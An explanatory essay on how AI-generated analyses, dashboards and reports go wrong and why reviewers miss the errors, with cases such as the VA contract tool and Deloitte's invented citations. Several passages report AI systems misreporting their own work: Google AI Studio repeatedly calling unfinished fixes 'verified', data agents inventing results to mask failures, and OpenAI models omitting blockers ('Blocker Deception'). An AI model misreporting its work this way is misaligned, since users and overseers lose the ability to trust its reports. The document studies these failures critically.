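| Study | What counts as an error | What it can miss |
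|---|---|---|
| Gathani and colleagues | Any of six components of the question is wrong in the code | Poor calculations that respect all six |
| Leviathan and colleagues | Technical faults in the page | Wrong content and wrong formulas |
| *When Interfaces Speak* | The database does not end in the exact expected state | Wrong figures on the screen that nobody saves |

The third study also gives a reason to distrust judgements based on looks. While training their small model, the researchers used a language model to score the forms it generated. The scorer gave high marks to plausible-looking forms whose controls didn't work or sent the wrong values. Claude Opus 5 then compared the scores with what happened when a simulated user tried the forms, and rewrote the scoring rules without human help.

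### Rules that nobody wrote down

An application needs more rules than its owner thinks to write. The school-trips application had a minimum-age rule because the teacher had asked for one. She hadn't asked for a rule to stop a class from visiting two different towns on the same day, which any colleague would have taken for granted, and the application allowed such visits.

In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) sent Google AI Studio a list of the faults they had found in a database it had generated. Some of the faults were missing rules. For example, a class that starts in the autumn of one year should only be able to take trips in that year or the next, but no rule enforced this. The table of trips, unlike the other tables, also had no rule to identify duplicates, so somebody could enter the same trip twice.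 The financial reports would then presumably count its income twice.

They also traced the misplaced headings in the financial table to two slightly different queries, one that fetched the figures and one that produced the headings. Only the first included an internal identification number as its first column, which shifted the headings out of line with the figures. Each query was fine on its own, so someone checking the SQL for the figures would have found nothing wrong with it.

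Google AI Studio, running on Gemini 3.8, worked for ten minutes and replied that all the requests were "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". The testers found that users of the new version could still change a birth date to any value, including the year 1. Several reports lacked the subtotals that the reply had listed as finished. Users could now edit a query, but running the edited version didn't change the results on the screen. The testers reported these faults too, and after more than an hour's work AI Studio again replied that everything was complete and verified. At least one of the functions it listed, copying selected cells from a report, still didn't work.

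The testers kept going and say they eventually obtained a version free of bugs, working in Romanian with prompts written mainly by the teacher. That is encouraging for people who don't program, but it's one application, and "free of bugs" means that two determined testers found no more. An office that relied on the first "verified" would have stopped several rounds too early.

Some generated applications lack rules about who may see or change a record. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one security weakness in 91.0% of the vibe-coded applications that their makers had put online, and access control failures were among the most common types. These failures affect the figures as well as privacy. If an application doesn't check who is making a change, anybody who finds the right address may be able to alter the numbers behind a report, and the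 report will display the altered numbers as usual.

### Sample data behind a finished screen

A new dashboard needs something to display, so models often fill it with invented data. The first version of the school-trips application came with real Romanian counties, towns and schools and a set of plausible invented pupils. The testers praised the quality of the sample data. Good sample data make an application easier to test, but they also make invented records harder to notice, because a pupil with an ordinary name at a real school is less obviously fake than one called "Test Test".

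Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, had three models from January 2025 write 27 mock-ups, nine of them dashboards for senior managers. The instructions asked for general statistics, performance trends and the most common problems, with sample data, and said the result should be "fully functional". The researchers found that the interface from one model, DeepSeek R1, did not handle the sample data correctly and that some filters and buttons did nothing. If a region filter does nothing, a manager who selects one region could read the national total as that region's figure without noticing the mistake.

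The experts who rated the mock-ups couldn't tell whether they were looking at a sketch, where a dead button is acceptable, or a working prototype, where it is a serious fault. An office would face the same problem. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, and dead buttons are probably less common now, but better-looking mock-ups make it even harder to tell a sketch from a working tool.

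*Lost in Code Generation* (2025) describes this as an old problem in a new setting. Software developers have long built quick prototypes to discuss with clients, and clients have long mistaken the polished ones for finished products. Those developers knew they had put off checking the data or securing the system, but someone who vibe codes an application may not realise that anything was put off. None of these studies shows an organisation making a decision based on leftover sample data, so it's unclear how often that happens.

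### Errors turned into ordinary numbers

When a program runs into a problem, such as a missing file, it raises an exception. Normally, the program then stops and displays an error message. Programmers can also write code that catches the exception and carries on, which is often sensible, since a missing logo shouldn't stop a sales report. It becomes dangerous when the code replaces a missing fact with an invented one:

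```python
try:
    rate = get_exchange_rate("EUR", "USD")
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
total_usd = total_eur * rate
```

Suppose a company has sold goods for €2 million and a euro is worth $1.10. This code gives $2.2 million when the exchange-rate service is working, but $2 million, with no message, when the service is down. The output is correct on most days, so a test on one of those days would find nothing wrong. The tool could run for months before the service failed while someone was preparing a quarterly report.

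Similar errors are easy to write into code. The code might return zero when a query fails, so the chart shows no sales for a region. It might skip rows it can't read, which makes the total too low. Or it might reuse yesterday's figures under today's date.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives the example of a function that is supposed to save data. If the save fails, the function writes a warning to a log but returns the status "ok", just as it does after a successful save. The function lacks what Parris calls "failure truthfulness", which means that a program's outputs match what actually happened inside it. A program can lack this quality even if it calculates everything correctly in normal conditions.

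Parris wrote a scanner that looks for 15 patterns of this kind, although two of them need a person to judge. Parris used it to compare 955 files attributed to AI with 955 from human-written projects, and found 0.435 serious cases per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files did worse in all three programming languages compared.

The ratio warrants caution. Parris worked alone and used a scanner designed to find the pattern the study was meant to demonstrate. Some of the flagged code may be deliberate and harmless, as with the missing logo. An earlier comparison of 600 files gave a ratio of only 1.32, so the size of the gap depends a lot on which files are sampled. People also write plenty of this code, at more than half the AI rate.

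Parris suggests that training is the cause. People who rate a model's code tend to give lower scores to a program that crashes than to one that returns a slightly wrong answer, so the model may learn to avoid crashes at the expense of accuracy. This is plausible, but counting patterns in finished files can't test it.

In a small experiment described in *AI Coding Degrades* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026), Jamie Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a short program that tried to add one to the values in a column that didn't exist. Twiss included the error message and asked each version ten times for corrected code without commentary. No code could really fix the problem, because somebody had to find out why the column was missing. GPT-4 gave a helpful answer every time. The newer GPT-5 added one to the row numbers instead, which produced a program that ran without an error but filled the new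 column with numbers unrelated to the data the user wanted.

The test covered only one task, with ten runs per model, and the request for code without commentary made the models less likely to explain the problem. It can't establish that newer models are worse in general, and scores on most programming tests have risen sharply since then. But it does show that a model can be capable enough to remove an error message and still leave the user worse off than the older model's answers did, since those directed the user to the missing column.

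Later evidence suggests that stronger agents still fail to notice some of their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects, where each request built on the code from the previous ones. Agents that could complete most of the requests separately completed only about half of the chains. They got through fewer than two chains in five without missing a request or breaking something that had worked before. When the agents started from their own code after someone had verified it, they did nearly as well as when they started from human code, so the failures came mainly from building on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Office tools often grow one request at a time too, and everything that staff add later can end up depending on a made-up fallback value from the first week.

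### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a tool that had several of these faults. An order from President Trump had given the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals, 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no background in health care or government, started work on 17 March and wrote the first version of a review tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool used OpenAI models to read contracts and labelled more than 2,000 of them "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could supposedly do without them.

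ProPublica explained in a separate analysis of the tool's code that it worked in two passes. The first extracted facts such as the contract number and total value, and the second classified the contract as munchable or not. In both passes, the code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said that only an older model was available under the VA's existing agreements. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

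Cutting a document short causes no error message. The model answers from the opening pages, which in these contracts contained only thin summaries, and its answer looks the same as one based on the whole contract. The instructions also told the model to consider whether prices were reasonable, which it could hardly judge from a few pages and without knowing what such services normally cost.

In its first pass, the tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times. Sometimes the model read an outdated version of a contract, and sometimes it picked up an unrelated number from the page. There was no need to have a model extract the values, because the correct ones were available in USASpending, a public database.

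The second pass depended on terms that the instructions didn't define. The model was supposed to spare work that directly supported patient care, but the instructions included little information about what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from clinical care, and it also flagged a core part of the VA's own purchasing system. More than 500 contracts ended up on the list because the instructions named their kind of work as something VA staff could easily do themselves.

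One contract shows how the tool handled missing information. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. The second pass cited the lack of evidence that the contract involved essential medical work, classed it as administrative support by default, and labelled it "munchable", a recommendation to cancel it. The contract actually paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The default classification was a fallback value, like an exchange rate of 1.0. With no data, the tool should have returned "unknown" and flagged the contract for someone to read.

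The errors also leaned toward flagging too many contracts. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added to the instructions in response to past mistakes covered cases where the model had flagged too few. Nobody seems to have made a similar correction for contracts that the tool flagged wrongly. Lavingia recalled that a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

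The tool's errors are much clearer than their consequences. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review". Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, said VA staff had later corrected the wrong values, and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. It defended the review as a "commonsense precedent".

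ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA later cancelled. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for analysis of blood samples for a research project. The tool's label may not have caused the cancellations, since the VA was looking for cuts anyway and might have chosen some of the same contracts without the tool.

The quality of the human review is also uncertain. VA employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia's analysis, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. It's unclear whether the same limits applied to the munchable list.

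Outsiders had trouble establishing which contracts the VA had ended. The VA said there were nearly 600. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 and said the department's lists had left out dozens and contained significant errors. It also reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and cited the use of the AI tool as a further concern. To determine the tool's role, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers read besides the label for each cancelled contract.

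## Written reports that the evidence does not support

Even when a query returns the right figures, a model usually has to put them into words, and it can go wrong there too. Suppose revenue per active customer was 250 in the second quarter and 200 in the third, and the query returned both figures correctly. A model writing the quarterly report could still produce any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Problem | What would settle it |
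|---|---|---|
| "Revenue per customer fell by 25%." | It fell by 20%. The model divided by the wrong figure. | The two figures |
| "It fell because customers moved to cheaper plans." | Nobody examined the cause. | Data on changes of plan |
| "A Retail Institute study found the same trend." | The study doesn't exist. | A search for the study |
| "A crisis at our payment provider disrupted sales." | A data request failed, and the model took the error message for news. | The software's log |

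A reader with the query results can correct only the first sentence. The second might be true, since customers do move to cheaper plans, but the model's input contained no evidence for it.

### A cause that the agent never tested

Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and their colleagues saw several of these problems when they tested data agents for *DSAEval* (2026). They ran 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 641 data-science tasks that each required a final report.

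In failed runs, the researchers found reports that presented accuracy scores, settings and model designs as fact when the code had never produced them. They call this "result hallucination and failure masking", because an invented score hides the program's failure. They don't say how often it happened, although they had AI judges mark whether each report matched its code. The strongest models of December 2026 are also well ahead of the ones the study tested.

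Nearly all the runs scored below full marks, and in 41.8% of those the judges also criticised how agents presented or interpreted results. That category covers poor charts as well as wrong conclusions.

One of the study's sample reports has a subtler fault, which the researchers don't discuss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to use a program called VADER to rate 732 social-media posts as positive, neutral or negative. The posts already had 279 different labels, such as "Joy" and "Renewed Effort", so the agent also compared VADER's ratings with these labels. It reported that they agreed on 42.62% of posts and explained that the labels contained nuances that VADER had merged into broader categories.

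The agent's code suggests another explanation. To make the comparison, the agent used a list of keywords to sort the 279 labels into positive, negative and neutral. Any label that matched no keyword, such as "Renewed Effort", became neutral. This made 422 posts neutral, while VADER rated only 82 that way, so at least 340 of the 420 disagreements were posts that the agent's code had made neutral by default.

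Some of those labels may have been neutral, so the keyword list isn't necessarily to blame for all 340. But the agent didn't check this before it gave a cause. A company that read this report might conclude that VADER handles its customers' comments badly, when much of the gap could come from a hastily written keyword list. An AI judge marked the report as consistent with the code. The 42.62% figure does match the code's output, but comparing a report's figures with that output doesn't test its explanations.

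### A software fault written up as industry news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to turn notes and articles into digests that the system sends to Wu's phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal.

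In four of the 22 incidents, the system delivered invented content. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", meaning that a system turns an internal error into output that is coherent, fits the context and is false. Most of the 22 incidents did not involve false text. For example, one was a backup that failed for 60 days, and another was a new job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

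The clearest case began with one bad character:

1. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a model in batches, to pick out interesting signals. A later request would ask a model to combine the signals into one analysis.
2. Some text from the web contained a malformed character. The program preparing the request stopped halfway, and an incomplete request went out.
3. The receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", an ordinary reply to a garbled request.
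4. The job printed this message to the same channel as its results. The next program collected everything in that channel and stored it as signals.
5. The final request told the model to find themes across the signals. The model found error messages there and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

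There was no crisis. The most important repair was adding three characters, `>&2`, which send log messages to a separate channel from the results. Wu writes that every component in this chain succeeded, but the logging function arguably did not, because it let log messages mix with the results. Still, the software did report the error, and a person who found "HTTP Error 400" in a table of results would have known that something was broken, but the model replaced that message with fluent prose.

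In another incident, the system had saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. When Wu asked an unrelated question thirty-six minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give a background program access to the whole disk. In a third, an evening digest announced the public release of Wu's own software and cited an invented source. The model had received an unlabeled list of relevant research papers and inferred that the software had been released.

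In the fourth incident, the model request for a weekly review failed, and a fallback script printed leftover headings as if they were the review. The status file wrongly recorded that a model had written it. The result looked normal enough that the error went unnoticed for weeks. This is the same mistake as the exchange rate of 1.0, because in both cases a fallback was presented as a real result.

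Wu estimates that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the 22 failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, caught almost none. That is partly true by definition, because a fault that a test caught would never have become a silent incident. It is still a poor result for so many tests, and it happened because they checked whether the code ran as its writers expected and none checked the digest itself.

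Wu later gave the models stricter instructions, such as never to invent facts and to label each claimed connection as strong or weak. In one job, the patterns named in the instructions, such as long chains of causes, then fell by 53% to 92%. Because the instructions named those patterns, the drop doesn't show that the remaining text was true. Wu treats such instructions as the last defence, after keeping error messages out of the model's input.

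The study covers eight weeks of one system with an unusually attentive owner, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without an outside rater. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision, which is awkward because the paper is about language models producing convincing text. Wu responds that anyone can trace the numbers to the project's public files.

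The sample contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The system mostly ran on models from the Qwen3 family. A stronger model might well have recognised the error messages as errors, but it could not have prevented the fallback script from printing headings.

### What agents leave out about their own work

A user who can't read code depends on the agent's own account of what it did, such as the summary that OpenAI's in-house data agent puts beside each answer. But a model writes that summary too, and it can omit an important fact. For example, if the September sales file is missing, an agent might calculate the third-quarter total from July and August alone. Unless the summary mentions this, a reader could mistake the missing data for low sales and wouldn't know to find the file or wait for it.

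This problem persists in the strongest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that users or developers wouldn't want. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

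Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026).

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that builds its own reporting tool on the same models doesn't automatically get those instructions, and would presumably have to write and test its own. The two results also show that a model can behave better during a task yet give a less complete account of what it did, so good conduct is not a reliable sign of full disclosure.

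### The Deloitte Australia report

Invented sources have cost Deloitte money. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000. The final report was dated 4 July 2025.

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, looked at the references before publication. Emails it later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems on 1 July, nine about broken links in footnotes and three about page numbers. So someone had clicked on the links, but apparently nobody had looked for the cited books and articles that had no links.

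Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors in Deloitte's report. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book that was unfamiliar to Rudge and outside Crawford's field. Rudge concluded at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". Few other readers would have known Crawford's work well enough to be suspicious.

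Deloitte's report cited two books by Crawford that don't exist. The firm's list of corrections includes six footnotes to one of them, most with different page numbers, which made the book look well used. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The most serious error was a quotation attributed to a federal judge, whose name the report misspelled. It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and its reference for the case led to an unrelated migration dispute.

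Department staff also checked each footnote. They marked many as accurate and several as "Unable to find". Others contained small errors, which are harder to spot. One footnote had the correct title of a parliamentary report but the wrong committee, and another mixed up the first names of the two authors it cited.

Deloitte at first described the problem as minor. When a journalist asked about the references on 22 August, it drafted a statement that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and told the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the judge's quotation, and Deloitte eventually had to rewrite the report's summary of that court case as well.

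The cause became known in September. A second set of letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that its own staff used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte said this had probably contributed to the errors. The client had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary in charge, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause.

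On 26 September, Deloitte delivered a corrected version that replaced the false references, revised the court summary and added a disclosure about AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte described the disclosure as a record of the agreed technical work, so readers wouldn't learn from it where the false citations had come from.

Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood, and the department said that the substance of the review remained the same. Deloitte may well be right, because many of the report's footnotes refer to interviews and internal documents, and findings about what a computer system does don't depend on the missing law book.

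Deloitte replaced the non-existent book with the same real book chapter in all six footnotes and said this did not affect the report's substance. If so, the argument probably never depended on the source it cited. Deloitte's own chief risk officer also oversaw the check that confirmed the findings. To verify the findings independently, an outsider would have to trace each one back to the code, document or interview behind it.

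Rishniw asked for a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. CFO Dive later reported that the department had confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000. In an apology letter that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on how organisations use AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, had found the errors, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* adds that the Financial Times verified them. GPTZero benefits from such publicity, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

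GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that people and AI systems reuse reports from large consulting firms because they trust them. If a data agent had cited KPMG's report while it was online, a reader who checked the reference would have found the false claim in a real document from a well-known firm.

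## Why readers and reviewers miss the errors

Readers of AI-generated figures often choose a check that can't reveal the error. Similarly, testing the links in Deloitte's footnotes could not have exposed invented books that had no links.

### Marketing staff who expected mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested reviewers under favourable conditions. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a fictional television company. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model much less capable than those of December 2026, wrote the code. Participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where it didn't match the code.

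Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best would receive a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the group didn't find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI looked for the advertising spending that would maximise sales but considered only amounts within the range the company had already tried. Nobody mentioned this, though no statistics are needed to see that a company can spend more than it ever has before.

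A lack of technical training explains only part of the result, since nearly three-quarters of the flaws that participants identified involved technical content. They often judged a method in general terms without examining its steps. One marketing associate called the AI's comparison of two forecasting models "a productive idea". The AI had reported the better model's error as about 134 million, an average of squared errors. The square root, about 11,600, is in the same units as sales, so a reader could have compared it with a normal week's sales to judge whether the forecast was useful.

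Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and gave them new AI analyses for the same tasks. Each person judged four analyses split into clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. The format made the biggest difference in a pricing task, where the question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000.

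| How the analysis was presented | People who found the single-price flaw |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple flaw. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were also very small, and even if the format made no difference, separate steps would beat plain text by this much about 9% of the time by chance.

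### Why omissions are harder to see

Virk and Liu's first group noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. In the first task, nobody named the variables that the AI should have added. Most people also failed to notice that the AI's explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

A reader can find a wrong statement by questioning each sentence, but noticing a missing step requires an independent idea of what a complete analysis would contain. For example, every line was valid in the query that failed to exclude trial accounts, so a line-by-line check would not have revealed the omission.

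Missing information about the data is just as hard to spot. Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026) quotes a marketer, Chris Todd, who asked an AI to analyse several hundred call transcripts. The AI used four of them and gave a confident analysis without saying so. Nothing in the text would have prompted a reader to ask how many transcripts it had used.

### What a glance or a spot check can reveal

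People who make charts for a living are suspicious of AI output, but many of their checks are light. For *Vibe Analysis* (2026), Spivak, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 18 data-visualisation practitioners from eight countries in September and October 2025. Most said they didn't fully trust the models they used, and one had a rule to "never trust LLM output". The table shows how many mentioned each kind of check, with an example of an error it could miss.

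| Check | Practitioners out of 18 | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 | A believable total that leaves out some customers |
| Spot-checking a few data points | 5 | Records that the query dropped |
| Comparing descriptive statistics | 5 | Every record counted twice |
| Running the code | 4 | Any error that doesn't stop the program |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 | A wrong definition of "active customer" |
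| Reading the code | 2 | A mistake in the source data |

One practitioner compares "the min, the max, the middle" with the source data. This check would expose an impossible value or a badly shifted column. It would miss a faulty join that makes every record appear twice, because the total doubles but the minimum, maximum, median and average stay the same.

In a spot check, the user usually picks a few figures from the output and looks them up in the source, so the check can't include a record that never reached the output. Spot checks also rarely find uncommon errors. If 1% of the records are wrong, five random checks have about a 5% chance of including one. A user would need to check about 300 records for a 95% chance.

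Readers spot errors at a glance most easily when they already know what the result should look like. One practitioner asked a model to shade certain American states on a map. The model missed one and, when asked to add it, also coloured the whole Eastern seaboard. Most Americans would notice that immediately, but few people know in advance what a chart of quarterly sales should look like.

Another practitioner said the most common problem was code that runs but groups the data wrongly or uses a poor default setting. The results "usually look very fine at first glance". Chat tools often show a chart without its code, and some of the practitioners work in programs such as Excel and Tableau and couldn't have checked the code anyway. The practitioners described their own habits in the interviews, so they may check even less than they said.

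### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement, probably contributes to missed errors, but it can't explain all of them. Virk and Liu's participants had a warning and a financial reason to be suspicious, and they still missed most flaws. In Databox's survey, 69% of business users said they often or always used AI for analysis that they shared with leadership, but only 39% said they fully trusted it for that work.

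People become less willing to use a tool when they see it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting data. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

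Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The more likely someone thought the tool was to succeed, the more it made sense to bid.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column gives a rough value for each try, calculated as the $0.50 reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had seen. It is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the second stage. Bids fell by about 22% between the first row and the last, while the value of a try fell by 44%. People reacted to errors in the right direction, but much less strongly than the change in success rate would justify. They also bid below the value of a try in every row, which looks more like caution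 than blind trust.

The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. If the same holds for office tools, users may lose no more trust in a model that gets an easy sum wrong than in one that gets a difficult forecast wrong.

Participants in this experiment saw whether each attempt had failed and then received a summary of the error rate, which nobody provides at work. If a tool gets half its answers wrong and the user notices only a fifth of those errors, the tool will appear to fail one time in ten. Even people with no bias toward machines may therefore rely on a bad tool because they never noticed most of its mistakes.

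### Polished output

A result that looks finished may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which its model Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a small application, with 8,621 conversations in which it didn't. When there was an artifact, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

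Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that the same users clarified their goals more often at the start, by 14.7 points, but it warns that the data show only a correlation. People who ask for an application may differ from people who ask for advice, and they may also test the application after leaving the conversation, which wouldn't appear in the data.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of good writing from that of harder tasks.

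SAS, which sells analytics software, asked 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries why they had overridden an AI's decisions. According to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), the most common reason was that the AI hadn't sufficiently explained its answer. Respondents cited this more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. If managers mainly reject unexplained answers, they could be more likely to accept a wrong figure with a fluent explanation than a correct figure with none.

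### Time pressure and responsibility for checking

Checking takes time, and people often use AI to save time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes this point and cites a March 2026 paper about service workers who don't validate AI output. Axios says the main cause was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. The paper appears to be Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking*, which a journal accepted on 4 March. Le and Kunz give a more specific explanation than Axios does, attributing the problem mainly to workers not feeling accountable for checking.

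They ran six experiments with 1,370 people in total. In the first, some participants read that they had to verify the AI's work thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the result. The other experiments used similar instructions. In one of these, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI-written report on customer feedback. The report said that customers liked the colour options, which no customer had mentioned.

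Workers who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as deliberately neglecting to validate AI output, and higher scorers were more likely to accept the wrong report. But accountability explained only about 6% of the variation in complacency among the retail workers, so calling it the "primary driver" is a strong claim.

Another experiment examined workload, using an AI-written refund request that left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Feeling unaccountable had a clear effect on complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and the workload was also heavy. With just one of those conditions, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants only read that urgent tasks were waiting and nobody rushed them, so the experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than a test with a real deadline would be.

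Shared work can weaken checking too. In an experiment about a clinic's appointments, the AI left out a break the doctor had requested. Complacent participants were less willing to check AI output if they read that their work depended on a team, but not if they read that they worked alone. Something similar could happen with a dashboard that many people use, since each can assume that someone else has checked it.

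Le and Kunz also separate complacency from overreliance, the belief that the AI knows better. In their test, feeling unaccountable was linked to complacency but not to overreliance. Training staff about AI's limits might help those who trust the tool too much, but it does little for those who already expect errors and have no time to look for them.

### Rare errors

A reliable tool gives users few reasons to keep checking. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a new user's first twenty answers have a better than one-in-three chance of all being correct. Someone who checked all twenty would have spent hours without finding an error, and might reasonably stop. Axios raises the same worry, that people may stop fact-checking once AI is accurate often enough.

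Direct evidence for this is limited. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues didn't measure checking. The people who had seen the fewest errors bid the most, but even they had seen one failure in ten, and the strongest current models make far fewer mistakes than that on many tasks.

More accurate tools should lead to fewer wrong decisions overall, even if readers check them less. Suppose a tool gets 10% of its answers wrong and readers catch half of the errors, so 5% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If a better tool gets only 1% wrong, at most 1% can go unnoticed, even if readers stop checking. The danger is greater when a company sees the lower error rate and starts using the tool for more important decisions.

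### Surveys of errors that got through

Three software companies published surveys in 2026 about AI errors that had escaped review. Workiva reported its results in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), and Databox published its own report. Randall (2026) describes the third survey, by Macabacus, in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*. Lagonsin (2026) gives the size of Workiva's sample in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*.

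| Company and what it sells | Whom it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workiva: financial reporting software | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives | 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached board members or people outside the company |
| Macabacus: software for finance teams | Its own users | 62% believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
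| Databox: analytics software | Just over 100 business users | 74% had made a decision or shared work based on an AI number that proved wrong |

All three companies sell products that they present as part of the solution. The surveys also measure different things. Workiva asked about errors that an audit had detected, which is firmer evidence than a general impression. (Lagonsin writes that audits caught the errors before they reached boards, but Workiva's announcement says the errors had reached boards.) Many of the Macabacus users who believed an error had escaped chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so the Macabacus survey largely measures suspicion. None of the three surveys shows what share of AI-generated figures is wrong.

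*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 45% of executives in Workiva's survey were very confident in AI output without human review and another 39% were somewhat confident. At the firms Macabacus surveyed, 43% of junior staff said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior reviewers. The people who produce a document may therefore pass it on with fewer doubts than its reviewer would have.

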